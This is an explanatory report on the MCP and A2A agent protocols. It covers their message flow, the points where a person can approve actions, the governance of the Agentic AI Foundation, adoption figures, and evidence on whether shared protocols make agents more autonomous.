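# Shared AI Agent Protocols and the Prospects for Agreeing on Agent Limits

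## How agent protocols work and what counts as a limit

Agent protocols are published rules for the messages that pass between AI agents and other software. The two most widely adopted are the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent (A2A). MCP, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, covers how an agent uses outside tools and data. A2A, which Google released in April 2025, covers how one agent finds another and gives it a task. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete to sell AI models, but all three had adopted MCP within sixteen months of its release, according to AI Central's newsletter article *Protocols in Production* (2026).

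Competitors agreed quickly on how agents connect to the world. Whether they could also agree on what agents must not do depends partly on what that first agreement covers, which is less than the word "standard" may suggest. A connection protocol fixes the form of a message but mostly leaves open who decides to send it and whether anyone checks first.

### Agents, reach and autonomy

An AI agent is an AI model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which uses it to choose the next one. For example, a model works as an agent when a program lets it look up a customer's order, read the result and decide whether to look up something else. The same model is not an agent in this sense when it only drafts an apology to the customer as a chatbot.

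An agent's reach is the set of outside systems it can read from or act on. Its autonomy is how much it does, and for how long, without a person deciding or approving each step. Either can increase without the other, though people often confuse the two because the most discussed agents have a lot of both.

An agent's reach, meaning the systems it can act on, can change independently of its autonomy, meaning how much it can do without human approval. An assistant at an insurance firm might be connected to forty systems, including email, calendars, the claims database and the payment system, but have to wait for a clerk to click "allow" before every action. It has wide reach and almost no autonomy. Connecting it to another system would extend its reach without changing its autonomy. If the firm stopped requiring the clerk's approval, the assistant would become much more autonomous with no new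 connections. A coding agent that works through the night on hundreds of edits and test runs, but can access only a single folder on a computer with no internet connection, has a great deal of autonomy and hardly any reach.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) directly affects an agent's reach. According to its documentation, the standard covers only the exchange of context, not how an application uses its model. Two companies can therefore use MCP to connect the same model to the same tools and still build agents with very different degrees of autonomy. Whether wider reach tends to bring more autonomy in practice is an empirical question that reading the protocol can't settle.

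### The connector problem

A shared protocol can reduce the work of connecting AI applications to tools such as calendars, databases and payment services. Suppose there are 5 applications and 100 tools. Without common rules, each pairing needs its own connector, so the industry has to build up to 5 × 100 = 500 connectors. With one protocol, each application and each tool implements the rules once, for a total of 5 + 100 = 105 implementations.

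Connecting M applications to N tools takes up to M × N connectors without a shared protocol and M + N implementations with one. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) describes the situation before shared protocols as a patchwork of custom adapters, made worse because each model provider had its own format for calling tools. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calculates that 20 agent frameworks and 50 tool providers would need 1,000 connectors without a protocol but 70 implementations with one, a fourteenfold reduction.

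The size of the reduction is limited by the smaller of the two groups. The ratio MN/(M + N) is always less than both M and N, so with five applications the total falls by less than a factor of five, however many tools there are. (In the example, the factor is about 4.8.) The reduction is larger for a new application or tool. A sixth application would have needed 100 new connectors to work with all the same tools as the others, but under the protocol it needs one implementation. A new tool needs one implementation instead of five connectors.

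David Soria Parra, an engineer at Anthropic, had a smaller version of this problem: he was tired of copying code between the company's Claude desktop application and his code editor. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* (2025) recounts that he recognised a case of many applications each needing many integrations, and that he and his colleague Justin Spahr-Summers modelled MCP on the Language Server Protocol, which had already solved the equivalent problem for code editors and programming languages.

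The larger figure is an upper limit, since few applications ever needed every tool. The sums also leave out the work that each implementation still takes. In announcing its July 2026 specification, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported that implementers spend most of their integration time on authorization, which means establishing who may connect to what. Although the protocol removes duplicate adapters, companies still need to decide whom to let in. The protocol arguably makes that decision more pressing, since a company that publishes one MCP server makes its product usable by any compatible agent.

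### One tool call, step by step

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes how MCP divides work among three pieces of software. The host is the AI application that a person or company runs. The client is a connector inside the host, which creates one client for each server it uses. The server is a program that offers tools or data, and it can run on the same laptop as the host. The host keeps the full conversation, passes each server only the context that server needs, and prevents servers from seeing into one another. It also handles permissions and consent.

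Suppose an online shop runs a support agent, and a customer complains that the shop charged her twice for an $80 order. One of the host's clients connects to a server that controls access to the customer database.

The client first sends a `tools/list` request to find out what tools the server offers. The server replies with each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which formally specifies the inputs the tool expects. One tool in this example is `get_customer_history`, which takes a customer number. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows the list to vary with the credentials attached to the request, so a server can show a less trusted caller fewer tools. The reply also states how long the client may reuse the list before requesting it again.

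The host then combines the customer's message and the tool definitions into one prompt and runs the model on it. The model outputs the name of a tool and its arguments, in this case `get_customer_history` and the customer's number. This output is only text, and nothing reaches the database until the host acts on it, so this is the natural point for a check. The specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call at this stage, but it uses "should" rather than "must" and does not prescribe a particular way for the user to take part.

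If nothing stops the call, the client sends a request in JSON-RPC, a long-established format by which one program asks another to run a named function. The core of the request looks like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_customer_history",
    "arguments": { "customer_id": "C-1047" }
  }
}
```

The `method` field identifies the kind of request, `params` holds the tool's name and its inputs, and `id` lets the client match the reply to the request. A real message also includes metadata with the protocol version and the features the client supports.

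The server checks the inputs, runs the query and sends back a result under the same `id`. The result may be plain text, an image or structured data. If an error occurs in the tool itself, for example because it needs a future date and received a past one, the server marks the result as an error and explains the problem. The host should pass this on to the model so that it can correct the arguments and try again. Either way, the result goes into the model's context and the loop resumes. The model now has a purchase record with two $80 charges a minute apart, and it chooses its next action.

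Besides tools, a server can offer resources, which are data such as the contents of a file, and prompts, which are ready-made instructions that a user can pick from a menu. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) of server features distinguishes the three by who controls them. The user invokes prompts, the application decides which resources to attach, and the model decides when to call tools. Tools matter most for any discussion of limits because the model chooses by default whether to act with them.

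### What changed in July 2026

The exchange above follows the specification dated 28 July 2026. Under the previous version, of November 2025, the client had to send an `initialize` message before it could make a useful request. Through this message, client and server agreed on a protocol version and on the features each supported. A server reached over the web could then issue a session number, which the client had to attach to everything it sent afterwards. *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* (2026), from the Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation body that holds MCP, compares the two versions. It shows that a tool call, which used to be tied to earlier steps by its session number, can now be sent on its own.

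Sessions had become a problem for large services, which run many copies of their server behind a load balancer that spreads incoming requests among them. A request with a session number failed if it reached a copy that had no record of the session. Operators had to share session records among the copies or send each client back to the same copy.

The new version removes the opening handshake and the session. Every request includes the protocol version and what the client supports, so any copy of the server can answer it. Engineers call this kind of protocol stateless. A client can learn a server's features in advance by sending an optional `server/discover` request, which every server must support.

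Some work still needs continuity from one call to the next. In the specification's example, one call creates a shopping basket and returns an identifier, and the model supplies that identifier as an ordinary argument when it later calls the tool that adds an item. Previously, a session number hidden in the connection linked the calls. The protocol's maintainers consider the change an improvement because the model can carry an identifier from one tool to another, which it could not do with the session number.

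The redesign also changed how a server asks the user a question during a call. Previously, the server sent a request to the client over a connection that both sides held open. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) describes the replacement, in which the server returns a result marked `input_required` that lists what it needs, and the client collects the answers and resends the original call with them attached. A refund tool could use this to ask "Refund $80 to this card?" before any money moves. The database company Supabase could not easily ask such questions before, because its server already ran without sessions. It plans to have its tools ask the user to confirm the cost of a new project, or a query that would delete data, before they act. For these questions, Model Context Protocol (2026) requires the client to give the user a clear way to decline or cancel.

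Statelessness also affects enforcement. A server must process each request on its own, without inferring anything from earlier requests on the same connection. It can keep its own records, as a payments server should, but it does not receive the whole conversation. The server can therefore easily enforce a rule about a single call, such as a cap on the size of a refund. A rule about behaviour over time, such as "after one refusal, do not look for another way to get the refund paid", needs the fuller record that only the host has.

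In a smaller change on the server's side, web requests must now show the method and the tool's name in their headers, the labels on the outside of a message. This lets a gateway, the checkpoint through which a company routes its traffic, block a call to a forbidden tool without opening the message body.

### Handing work to another agent

The support agent has found the double charge but can't access the payments system. A separate billing agent issues refunds, and a different company may well run it. MCP has no messages designed for this handover. An MCP call names an exact tool and exact inputs. The shop now wants to state only a goal and let another agent work out the steps, which is what A2A is for.

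The support agent first needs to find a suitable partner. Each agent that accepts work through A2A has an Agent Card, a machine-readable document that lists what the agent can do, what input it accepts and where to reach it. The support agent retrieves the billing agent's card and finds refunds on the list. A card is a self-description, as *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out in arguing for independently verifiable credentials instead. Since version 0.3, which Google's project released in July 2025, A2A has let operators sign their cards. A signature helps establish who issued the card but cannot show that the agent does the job well.

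The support agent then creates a task to refund $80 to customer C-1047 for a duplicate charge and attaches the two payment records. It leaves out the rest of the conversation, which the billing agent doesn't need. The billing agent sends status updates as it works. A2A supports both immediate and delayed replies, so the refund could go through in seconds or take until the next day.

The billing agent pays the money back through MCP. Its own host follows the same sequence as before (a list of tools, a choice by the model, a `tools/call` request), this time using a server connected to the payments system. When the payment succeeds, the billing agent reports the task as complete through A2A, and the support agent writes to the customer. AI Central uses a similar refund to show how the two protocols work together, with MCP linking each agent to its tools and A2A linking the agents to each other.

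The billing agent's memory, reasoning and tool setup stay private throughout. Companies want this because it lets them offer an agent's services without exposing proprietary data or methods. But the shop sees only that the task went from open to complete. From the update alone, it cannot tell whether a clerk approved the refund, a fixed rule allowed it, or the model went ahead on its own.

### Where a person could refuse

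The refund passes six points at which a person could approve or refuse what happens next.

| Point in the refund | Protocol in use | What a person could approve or refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The shop sets up the support agent | MCP | Any connection to the customer database |
| The support agent's model has chosen `get_customer_history`, but the client has not yet sent the request | MCP | This lookup, for this customer |
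| A server answers a call with `input_required` | MCP | The particular action the server asks about |
| The support agent has picked a billing agent but has not yet created the task | A2A | The handover, and the customer data that goes with it |
| The billing agent's model has chosen to pay, but its client has not yet called the payments system | MCP, inside the billing agent | The payment |
| The billing agent has reported the refund, but the support agent has not yet written to the customer | Neither | The message to the customer |

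The shop could put an employee at every point it controls, or at none, and the messages between the programs would look the same apart from an occasional `input_required` exchange. Reach and autonomy are therefore independent in a working system too. Both versions of the support agent reach the customer database directly and the payments system through the billing agent, but only one waits for people.

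The points also differ in what is at stake and who controls them. Money moves only at the fifth, which is inside the billing agent. If another company runs that agent, the shop can require by contract that a person approve each payment, but it cannot watch the approval happen. Any two AI companies that promised each other to keep people in charge of certain actions would have the same problem, because each would be relying on the other's word about events inside a system it cannot inspect.

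### Access, conduct and development limits

People who call for limits on AI agents can mean quite different things, and the protocols bear on each to a different degree.

An access limit is a rule on what an agent may connect to and with whose permission. In the refund example, the shop might let the support agent read the customer database but give credentials for the payments system only to the billing agent. In MCP, the host can already enforce such a rule by declining to open a connection, and the server can enforce it by leaving a tool off the list it shows to a caller without the right credentials.

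A conduct limit is a rule on what a deployed agent may do, such as which actions need human approval. The billing agent's operator might let it issue refunds of up to $100 on its own and require a clerk's approval for anything larger. The agent is already allowed to connect to the payments system, and the rule governs how it uses that connection. The operator could enforce the rule in the host, which would pause before a larger refund, or in the payments server, which would reply with a request for confirmation. The rule is a conduct limit in either case because the term depends on what the rule covers, not on which program enforces it.

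A development limit is a rule on how fast or how far AI companies may advance or release their models. For example, several companies might agree not to release any model above a stated level of capability until outside assessors have tested it. Protocol messages would not reveal a breach of that agreement, because a `tools/call` request from an untested model has the same fields as one from a model that passed every test. The request can carry the name and version of the client software, but Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) of the base protocol describes that name as self-reported and unverified, and advises against relying on it for security decisions. To hold one another to a development limit, companies would have to inspect each other's laboratories, which no message in MCP or A2A lets them do.

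## How rival companies came to share the same protocols

Rival AI companies came to share MCP and A2A through a series of separate decisions, most of them in 2025. Microsoft, OpenAI and Google adopted Anthropic's MCP in the spring of 2025, and Anthropic gave it to a neutral owner only that December. Dated statements show this order, though some retellings reverse it. The order affects what the episode can teach about agreement, because it means Anthropic's competitors adopted MCP while Anthropic still owned it.

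### OpenAI adopts a competitor's protocol

Anthropic released MCP on 25 November 2024. It said in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) that it did so because even the most capable models were cut off from the data people wanted them to use, partly due to the connector problem. According to Dubach's *MCP vs A2A in 2026*, the protocol carries the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify the software for free, including in commercial products. Competitors therefore needed no contract with Anthropic to use it.

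Toolmakers were among the first to adopt MCP. The code editor Cursor let its users add MCP servers in February 2025, and Microsoft soon built MCP into Copilot Studio, its product for making agents. *Open Standard for Tool Use and Data Access Gains Momentum*, an undated article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, places Microsoft's adoption in the month before the article was published. That month was probably March 2025, since the article describes OpenAI's rollout as just beginning, which would mean Microsoft adopted MCP either before OpenAI or within days of it.

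OpenAI announced support for MCP on 26 March 2025, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that "people love MCP and we are excited to add support across our products." The same day, OpenAI's account for developers told them they could connect MCP servers to the Agents SDK, its toolkit for building agents, in a post recorded by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). Anthropic, which created the protocol, was OpenAI's best-funded startup rival, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic's MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025). But developers had already built more than 6,000 MCP servers and connectors, by DeepLearning.AI's count, and OpenAI's customers could now use them without waiting for anyone to rebuild them.

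The rest of the rollout took about six months. According to Dubach, OpenAI added support to the Responses API, which other companies' software uses to call OpenAI's models, in May 2025, and to ChatGPT's developer mode in September.

Google followed OpenAI two weeks later. Wikipedia's *Model Context Protocol* cites a TechCrunch report of 9 April 2025 that Google would embrace the standard. The three companies had committed to MCP within five months of its release, far sooner than AI Central's figure of sixteen months suggests. Google and Microsoft gave their reasons that December, when they backed the foundation that took over MCP. Richard Seroter of Google Cloud argued that a new technology needs shared standards to spread widely, and that developers should be able to trust that what they build will work with everything else. Chris DiBona of Microsoft wanted developers to have a shared and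 transparent way to build agents.

Dubach compares OpenAI's decision to Apple's 1998 iMac, which had only USB ports and so pushed keyboard and printer makers to adopt a connector that had spread slowly since 1996. The comparison gives OpenAI a little too much credit, because many servers already existed by then and Microsoft probably moved first. Still, anyone who launched a competing tool protocol after March 2025 would have had to win developers away from one that Anthropic and OpenAI both supported.

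### Google's protocol absorbs IBM's

Google announced A2A at its Cloud Next conference on 9 April 2025, the same day as the TechCrunch report, and presented it as a complement to MCP. Rao Surapaneni, a vice president at Google Cloud, later explained in Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) that Google expected its customers to buy agents from several suppliers, and that those agents would have to work together.

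A2A reached neutral ownership much faster than MCP. In June 2025, about two months after launching A2A, Google donated it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after widely used open-source software such as the Linux kernel. The new project's founding organisations included Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft, the main competitors of Google's cloud business, along with Cisco, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow.

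IBM had its own protocol for the same job, the Agent Communication Protocol, which it merged into A2A in August 2025. Dubach reports that IBM's engineers joined A2A's technical steering committee, which gave IBM a say in the shared standard. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) treats the merger as a sign that the field was settling on one standard.

The same article claims that a group of direct competitors as broad as A2A's "only holds together under governance that no single participant controls". MCP's first year is evidence against this, since OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all adopted the protocol while a competitor controlled it. It is more plausible that neutral governance matters more the harder a protocol is to leave. A company that adds MCP support to a product can remove it later, whereas IBM was abandoning its own protocol and had more reason to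 care who would control the replacement. Swami Sivasubramanian of AWS made a similar argument when MCP changed hands, saying that developers could now invest in it confidently, knowing that it would stay open.

### Anthropic gives MCP away

The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) began with Block, the payments firm behind Square and Cash App. Block released an open-source agent framework called goose in January 2025 and then asked the Linux Foundation about a vendor-neutral home for it. Anthropic wanted the same for MCP. The Linux Foundation told The Stack, a technology news site, that the two companies decided one joint foundation would be stronger than two, and that OpenAI quickly joined with AGENTS.md, a file format for giving coding agents instructions about a project. It gave a commercial motive, saying the companies "want to make a market here".

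The three companies announced the AAIF on 9 December 2025, with goose, MCP and AGENTS.md as its founding projects. OpenAI (2025) argued that open standards make agents safer, easier to build and easier to move between platforms, and warned that without them agents might split into incompatible silos. Anthropic wanted MCP to stay open and neutral as it became critical infrastructure. In the founding announcement (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025), other backers gave reasons closer to their own business. Many developers run MCP servers on Cloudflare's network, and Cloudflare wanted them to build without fear of being locked in to one supplier. Bloomberg was using MCP in agents for finance and wanted the protocol to meet the requirements of regulated firms. Several of these statements mention safety, but none commits a company to restricting what its agents do.

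Anthropic's and OpenAI's statements of that day also show that rival companies had adopted MCP before the foundation was established. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products that had already adopted it, and OpenAI described itself as an early adopter and core contributor. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mistakenly credits the AAIF with bringing IBM's protocol into A2A, although that merger happened four months before the foundation existed.

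The timing of the foundation's best-known early success raises a similar question. On 26 January 2026 it launched MCP Apps, an extension that lets a tool return an interactive form or dashboard inside a conversation. OpenAI and Anthropic developed it together, and ChatGPT and Claude both support it. In its statement of 9 December, OpenAI mentioned that the two companies had announced the work the week before, when Anthropic still owned the protocol. MCP's move to neutral governance therefore can't have been a precondition for the collaboration, although Nalley (2026) attributes the collaboration to it in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*. The coming move may have encouraged the companies, since they had presumably been planning the foundation for some time.

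InfoQ's *OpenAI and Anthropic Donate AGENTS.md and Model Context Protocol* quotes a developer who objected that MCP was barely a year old and still turbulent, whereas Kubernetes had proved itself before the Linux Foundation built a foundation around it. The developer also doubted that MCP could support the conferences, courses and certificates that bring such foundations their income. The complaint about turbulence has held up fairly well, since the maintainers removed MCP's sessions and opening handshake the following July. The doubt about income looks weaker, because by September 2026 the AAIF was holding conferences on several continents and selling an MCP exam.

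### Who decides what in the foundation

Eight companies joined the foundation as platinum members, the highest tier: AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Stack reports that each paid $350,000. Gold membership costs $200,000. Below gold are silver members and, since 2026, associates, which include universities and public bodies. The table combines descriptions of this structure from The Stack and from Nalley, an AWS director who chairs the foundation's board.

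| Body | Who takes part | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Governing Board | The platinum members, plus a shared seat for gold members | Sets strategy and the budget, and approves new projects |
| Technical Committee | One representative of each platinum member | Sets the entry requirements for projects and reviews proposals |
| Working groups | Members of any tier | Send proposals to the board and the committee |
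| Project maintainers and steering committees | The people who run each project | Make the technical decisions, such as what MCP's messages contain |
| Linux Foundation | The parent organisation | Holds the trademarks |

The $350,000 therefore buys influence over which projects the foundation accepts and how it spends money, but not a vote on the text of MCP. The donation ended Anthropic's ownership of the protocol, but Anthropic stated that the protocol's own governance would stay the same, and Anthropic's David Soria Parra was still the lead maintainer in September 2026. If a majority of the board wanted MCP to require human approval for certain actions, it would still have to persuade the maintainers to write the rule.

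The working groups come closest to addressing agent limits. Nalley lists seven, including one on security and privacy and another on governance, risk and regulatory alignment. A third, on identity and trust, is to work on how agents can act autonomously while a person stays involved. Any member can take part in these groups, which only make proposals.

### A2A's place and the foundation's growth

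Sources disagree about whether A2A belongs to the AAIF, mostly because they date from different months. When Dubach updated his article in March 2026, A2A had its own governing body within the Linux Foundation, separate from the AAIF. Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* (2026), from April, still describes that arrangement. On 17 August 2026 the AAIF announced that A2A was joining it, and Axios confirmed the move with Google and the foundation. Ten days later A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) reported that the foundation had accepted A2A as a "Growth Stage" project. Both A2A and MCP now belong to the AAIF.

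The foundation's membership has also grown quickly. Its founding announcement lists 49 members: eight platinum, 18 gold and 23 silver. The AAIF later told Axios that it had started with fewer than 40, but its February announcement that 97 new members had brought the total to 146 also implies 49 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). It announced totals of 180 in May, 247 in August and 305 in October. The later arrivals include banks, universities, the US Army and the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology.

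The number of projects rose from three to ten over the same period. *Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools* (Deutscher, 2026) describes the four that arrived in October, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face and Alibaba. OpenAI's contribution, Open Responses, is a common template for the interfaces through which software calls AI models. Developers usually have to rewrite code to switch from one company's models to another's, and the template removes much of that work. This makes it easier for OpenAI's customers to leave, but because OpenAI modelled the template on its own interface, customers of other companies that adopt it can also switch to OpenAI more easily.

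### What the adoption counts measure

The most widely repeated figures for MCP date from its donation in December 2025. Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public servers and more than 97 million monthly downloads of the Python and TypeScript software development kits, which programmers use to build MCP into their own software. In its announcement the same day, the foundation gave the same number of servers but called them "published", a weaker claim because a published server may have no users.

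The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Launches MCPA Certification to Validate MCP Expertise*, dated 14 September 2026, puts monthly downloads at nearly half a billion. That would be a fivefold rise in nine months, but the new total covers all the kits in the project's top support tier, which may include more languages than the two Anthropic counted. The announcement also reports that ChatGPT users made 98 times as many tool calls in August as in January.

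Tool calls are a better measure than downloads because each call means an agent used a tool, but the foundation gives only the multiple by which calls grew. The starting level in January may have been low, since MCP Apps launched that month. Downloads are harder to interpret because automated software tests often fetch a fresh copy of each package every time they run, so one busy engineering team can generate thousands of downloads without adding a new user.

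Server counts have a different weakness because they give equal weight to a careful company's server and an abandoned weekend project. Xiong and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, observe that community-built servers vary in quality and have inconsistent permission models. Dubach cites research by the security company Astrix, which found that 53 percent of MCP servers rely on fixed credentials, such as long-lived keys, instead of the more secure method of granting access that MCP supports. He also tried to trace a popular claim that MCP lets companies deploy agents 40 to 60 percent faster, and found no survey, case study or named company behind it.

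The published count of organisations supporting A2A is a poor measure of its growth. Dubach reports more than 150 by July 2025, and the Linux Foundation gave the same figure in April 2026, as did the AAIF in August. Either the list stopped growing or nobody updated the number. Use of A2A may well have increased as Microsoft and AWS built it into their cloud platforms.

All these figures come from organisations that promote the protocols or from others repeating their claims. Together they make it very likely that MCP is widely used, but they don't show how many agents use it or how often a person approves what those agents do.

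### American control and Chinese members

All eight platinum members of the Agentic AI Foundation are based in the United States, and WIRED described the project as the work of "American AI giants". Critics can therefore argue that the foundation, which calls itself neutral, is a bloc of US companies that lets them steer infrastructure the rest of the world will depend on.

The foundation's defenders can point out that MCP's MIT licence and A2A's Apache 2.0 licence both let anyone use the protocol, or publish a changed version, without joining the AAIF or paying it. Membership is also open. SAP, Ericsson and the Dutch payments company Adyen were gold members from the start, and four large Chinese companies have since joined at that level: Huawei and Lenovo in February 2026, Alibaba in August and Ant Group in October. Alibaba said it joined because open collaboration helps make advanced AI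 affordable and accessible to everyone. Two months later the foundation accepted Alibaba's OpenSandbox project, which manages the closed environments where companies train and run agents.

These replies answer the charge of exclusion better than the charge of control. In its four membership announcements of 2026, the foundation named 32 new gold members and no new platinum ones. Together with the original 18, these 50 gold members would have paid $10 million at the listed price, compared with $2.8 million from the platinum tier. Yet the platinum members have the board seats and the whole Technical Committee, while the gold members share one seat, which Zhong Wu of the Canadian company Shopify took in January 2026. A Chinese company can therefore use the protocols freely, propose changes and contribute projects, but has little say in what the foundation funds or admits. Its strongest protection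 is the licence, which would let it keep using the existing version or develop its own if the foundation acted against its interests.

So far the largest Chinese companies have mostly chosen to adopt the shared protocols. Huawei has made A2A the standard way for Celia, the assistant built into its HarmonyOS operating system, to work with agents inside other companies' apps. Celia can hand an app's agent a long task or ask it for recommendations. Huawei controls HarmonyOS and could have required app developers to use a private protocol instead. Tencent's WeChat is connecting to assistants from Huawei and other phone makers in the same way, so that a user can ask the assistant to send a message or start a video call.

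These examples concern A2A. The evidence for MCP is less direct, because a company's membership in the foundation that holds MCP does not show how much its developers use the protocol. The examples also do not rule out Chinese alternatives. Xiong and colleagues caution that their survey of agent protocols relies mainly on English-language and public documents. It could easily have missed a protocol that Chinese companies use among themselves.

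## Whether shared protocols make agents more autonomous

Shared protocols have clearly widened the reach of AI agents and have probably made them somewhat more autonomous, but nobody has measured the effect on autonomy directly. Doing so would require comparing otherwise identical deployed agents with and without a shared protocol, and counting how often people stepped in. Each available study covers part of this comparison.

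The protocols could increase autonomy in four ways:

- Cheaper connections widen an agent's reach, so it has to stop less often to ask a person for something it can't get itself.
- Tools that change things, as well as read them, let an agent finish a task it would otherwise hand back.
- An agent that can delegate to another agent doesn't need a person to carry the work between them.
- A large stock of ready-made tools makes an unsupervised agent more useful, so companies have more reason to build one.

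### How long agents work without a person

The most direct measurements of autonomy come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The company timed each turn of Claude Code, its coding agent, from the start until the agent finished, asked a question or was interrupted by a user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat as many new users arrived.

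Anthropic doubts that better models, the obvious explanation, account for the whole increase, because the longest turns lengthened steadily instead of jumping with each new model. The steady rise gives that view some support, but users may need weeks to discover what a new model can do, which would make the increase gradual even if ability jumped. Anthropic also suggests that experienced users came to trust the agent and gave it more ambitious work, and that the product itself improved. It does not list MCP as a cause. The protocol was already ten months old when the rise began, although the growing supply of servers could have contributed.

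An agent's autonomy depends heavily on its user's permission settings. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users, so they were partly replacing advance approval with supervision during the work. Anthropic concludes that its models can handle more autonomy than people currently give them. If that is right, permission is often the main constraint, and connecting the agent to another system does not relax it.

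Many companies also keep their agents under close supervision. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) cites a survey of 306 practitioners, *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), in which 68 percent of those deploying agents restricted them, typically to no more than ten steps before a person intervened. Deployment has probably spread since then. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) cites a 2026 survey in which 57 percent of professionals reported having agents in production, but that figure doesn't measure how closely people supervise them.

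Interviews in TechTarget's *All agentic AI data access, orchestration hinges on these two standards* suggest that many companies' agents are also still simple. Mohamed Khalfallah of the consultancy Emerton Data said that companies were building single-task agents, which gather documents or perform basic computations. His firm uses MCP heavily to automate one process at a time for its clients. An executive at the software company Digital.ai similarly said that large enterprises were in the very early phases. These are second-hand accounts, but the speakers sell AI services and have little reason to understate their customers' progress. Emerton's work shows that a company can use a shared protocol heavily and still build agents with little autonomy.

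### Which interruptions wider reach could remove

There is strong evidence that agents' reach has widened. Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected public MCP servers from GitHub and from Smithery, an online registry, and used an AI model to remove entries that weren't really servers. The number of tools available grew about 36-fold in 13 months, from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,436 on 19,388 servers by February 2026. The true total is higher because companies also build private tools, which he could not count.

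It is harder to say how much autonomy this adds. One clue is Anthropic's analysis of why Claude Code stops on its own, based on 500,000 completed turns. The table lists the most common reasons. The last column is inferred from those reasons, not measured by Anthropic.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops | Could wider reach remove the stop? |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | No, because the user has to choose |
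| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Often, if a tool could fetch them |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Rarely |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | Partly, because someone must still grant access |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | No |

On this reading, wider access could help with at most a third of the stops. The other common reasons for stopping concern what the user wants or will allow. The share might well be higher outside software development. A coding agent usually has most of what it needs in the project folder, whereas an agent handling insurance claims may need information from a dozen systems.

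### Tools that act as well as read

An agent that can only read a bank statement has to leave any payment to a person, but one that can also make the payment may be able to finish the job. Stein therefore divided the tools into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified the tools, and human checkers agreed with its classifications 81 percent of the time.

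Action tools rose from 27 percent of downloads in November 2024 to 65 percent in February 2026. Among servers from registered companies, they rose from 21 to 71 percent. Most of the change came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. More specialised tools also multiplied, and the number of servers that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

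These percentages are based on downloads rather than on what agents did. Stein had download figures for 3,854 of the servers, and he counted each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. This probably exaggerates the shift. Microsoft's Playwright server, which lets agents control a browser, had 29 tools when Microsoft counted them, so one installation would add far more to the total than one of a typical small server. An action tool can also be harmless, such as one that edits a text file. Anthropic examined almost a million tool calls by its business customers' agents and judged that only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible.

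Having an action tool also does not mean that an agent uses it alone. Stein treats autonomy as a result of how people configure an agent, separate from the tools it has. In Anthropic's sample, 73 percent of the tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, though the company considers this an upper bound because its classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

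*OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing whether such tools help an agent finish its work. The researchers gave 158 MCP tools for seven common applications to agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. At each step, the agent could use either a tool or a click or keystroke. With 15 steps per task, OpenAI's o3 completed 20.4 percent of tasks with the tools and 8.3 percent without them. With 50 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet improved only from 40.1 to 43.3 percent.

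The tools helped partly because they save steps. Installing an extension in a code editor took at least four steps on the screen but only one with a tool. That saving matters more to an agent limited to 15 steps, which may explain part of o3's larger gain. The researchers also derived some of the tools from code that had already solved tasks in the same test. They removed tools that were too specific to one task, but the remaining set probably still suited the test better than an average collection of servers would.

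Better models and more steps made a bigger difference than MCP did. Without any tools, Claude 4 Sonnet with 50 steps scored almost 32 percentage points higher than o3 with 15. Adding the tools raised o3's score by about 12 points and Claude's by about 3. Both models are now old, so the exact gains are weak evidence about current agents. The experiment also tests the value of good tools more than the value of a shared protocol, because the same 158 tools in a private format would presumably have helped about as much.

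### Delegation without a human go-between

Suppose the online shop's support agent had no way to contact the billing agent. It would write a note about the double charge, and an employee would start the refund. With A2A, the support agent can send the request to the billing agent itself, though the shop can still choose to have an employee handle that step. In principle, this is the most direct way for a protocol to increase autonomy, because the agent's message replaces something a person used to do.

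There is little evidence that agents often delegate work to one another. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues checked 36.1 million internet domains for A2A's Agent Cards and found only 310 valid ones, which suggests that agents rarely find one another and delegate work on the open web. The search could not detect agents inside company networks, where much of the delegation may take place.

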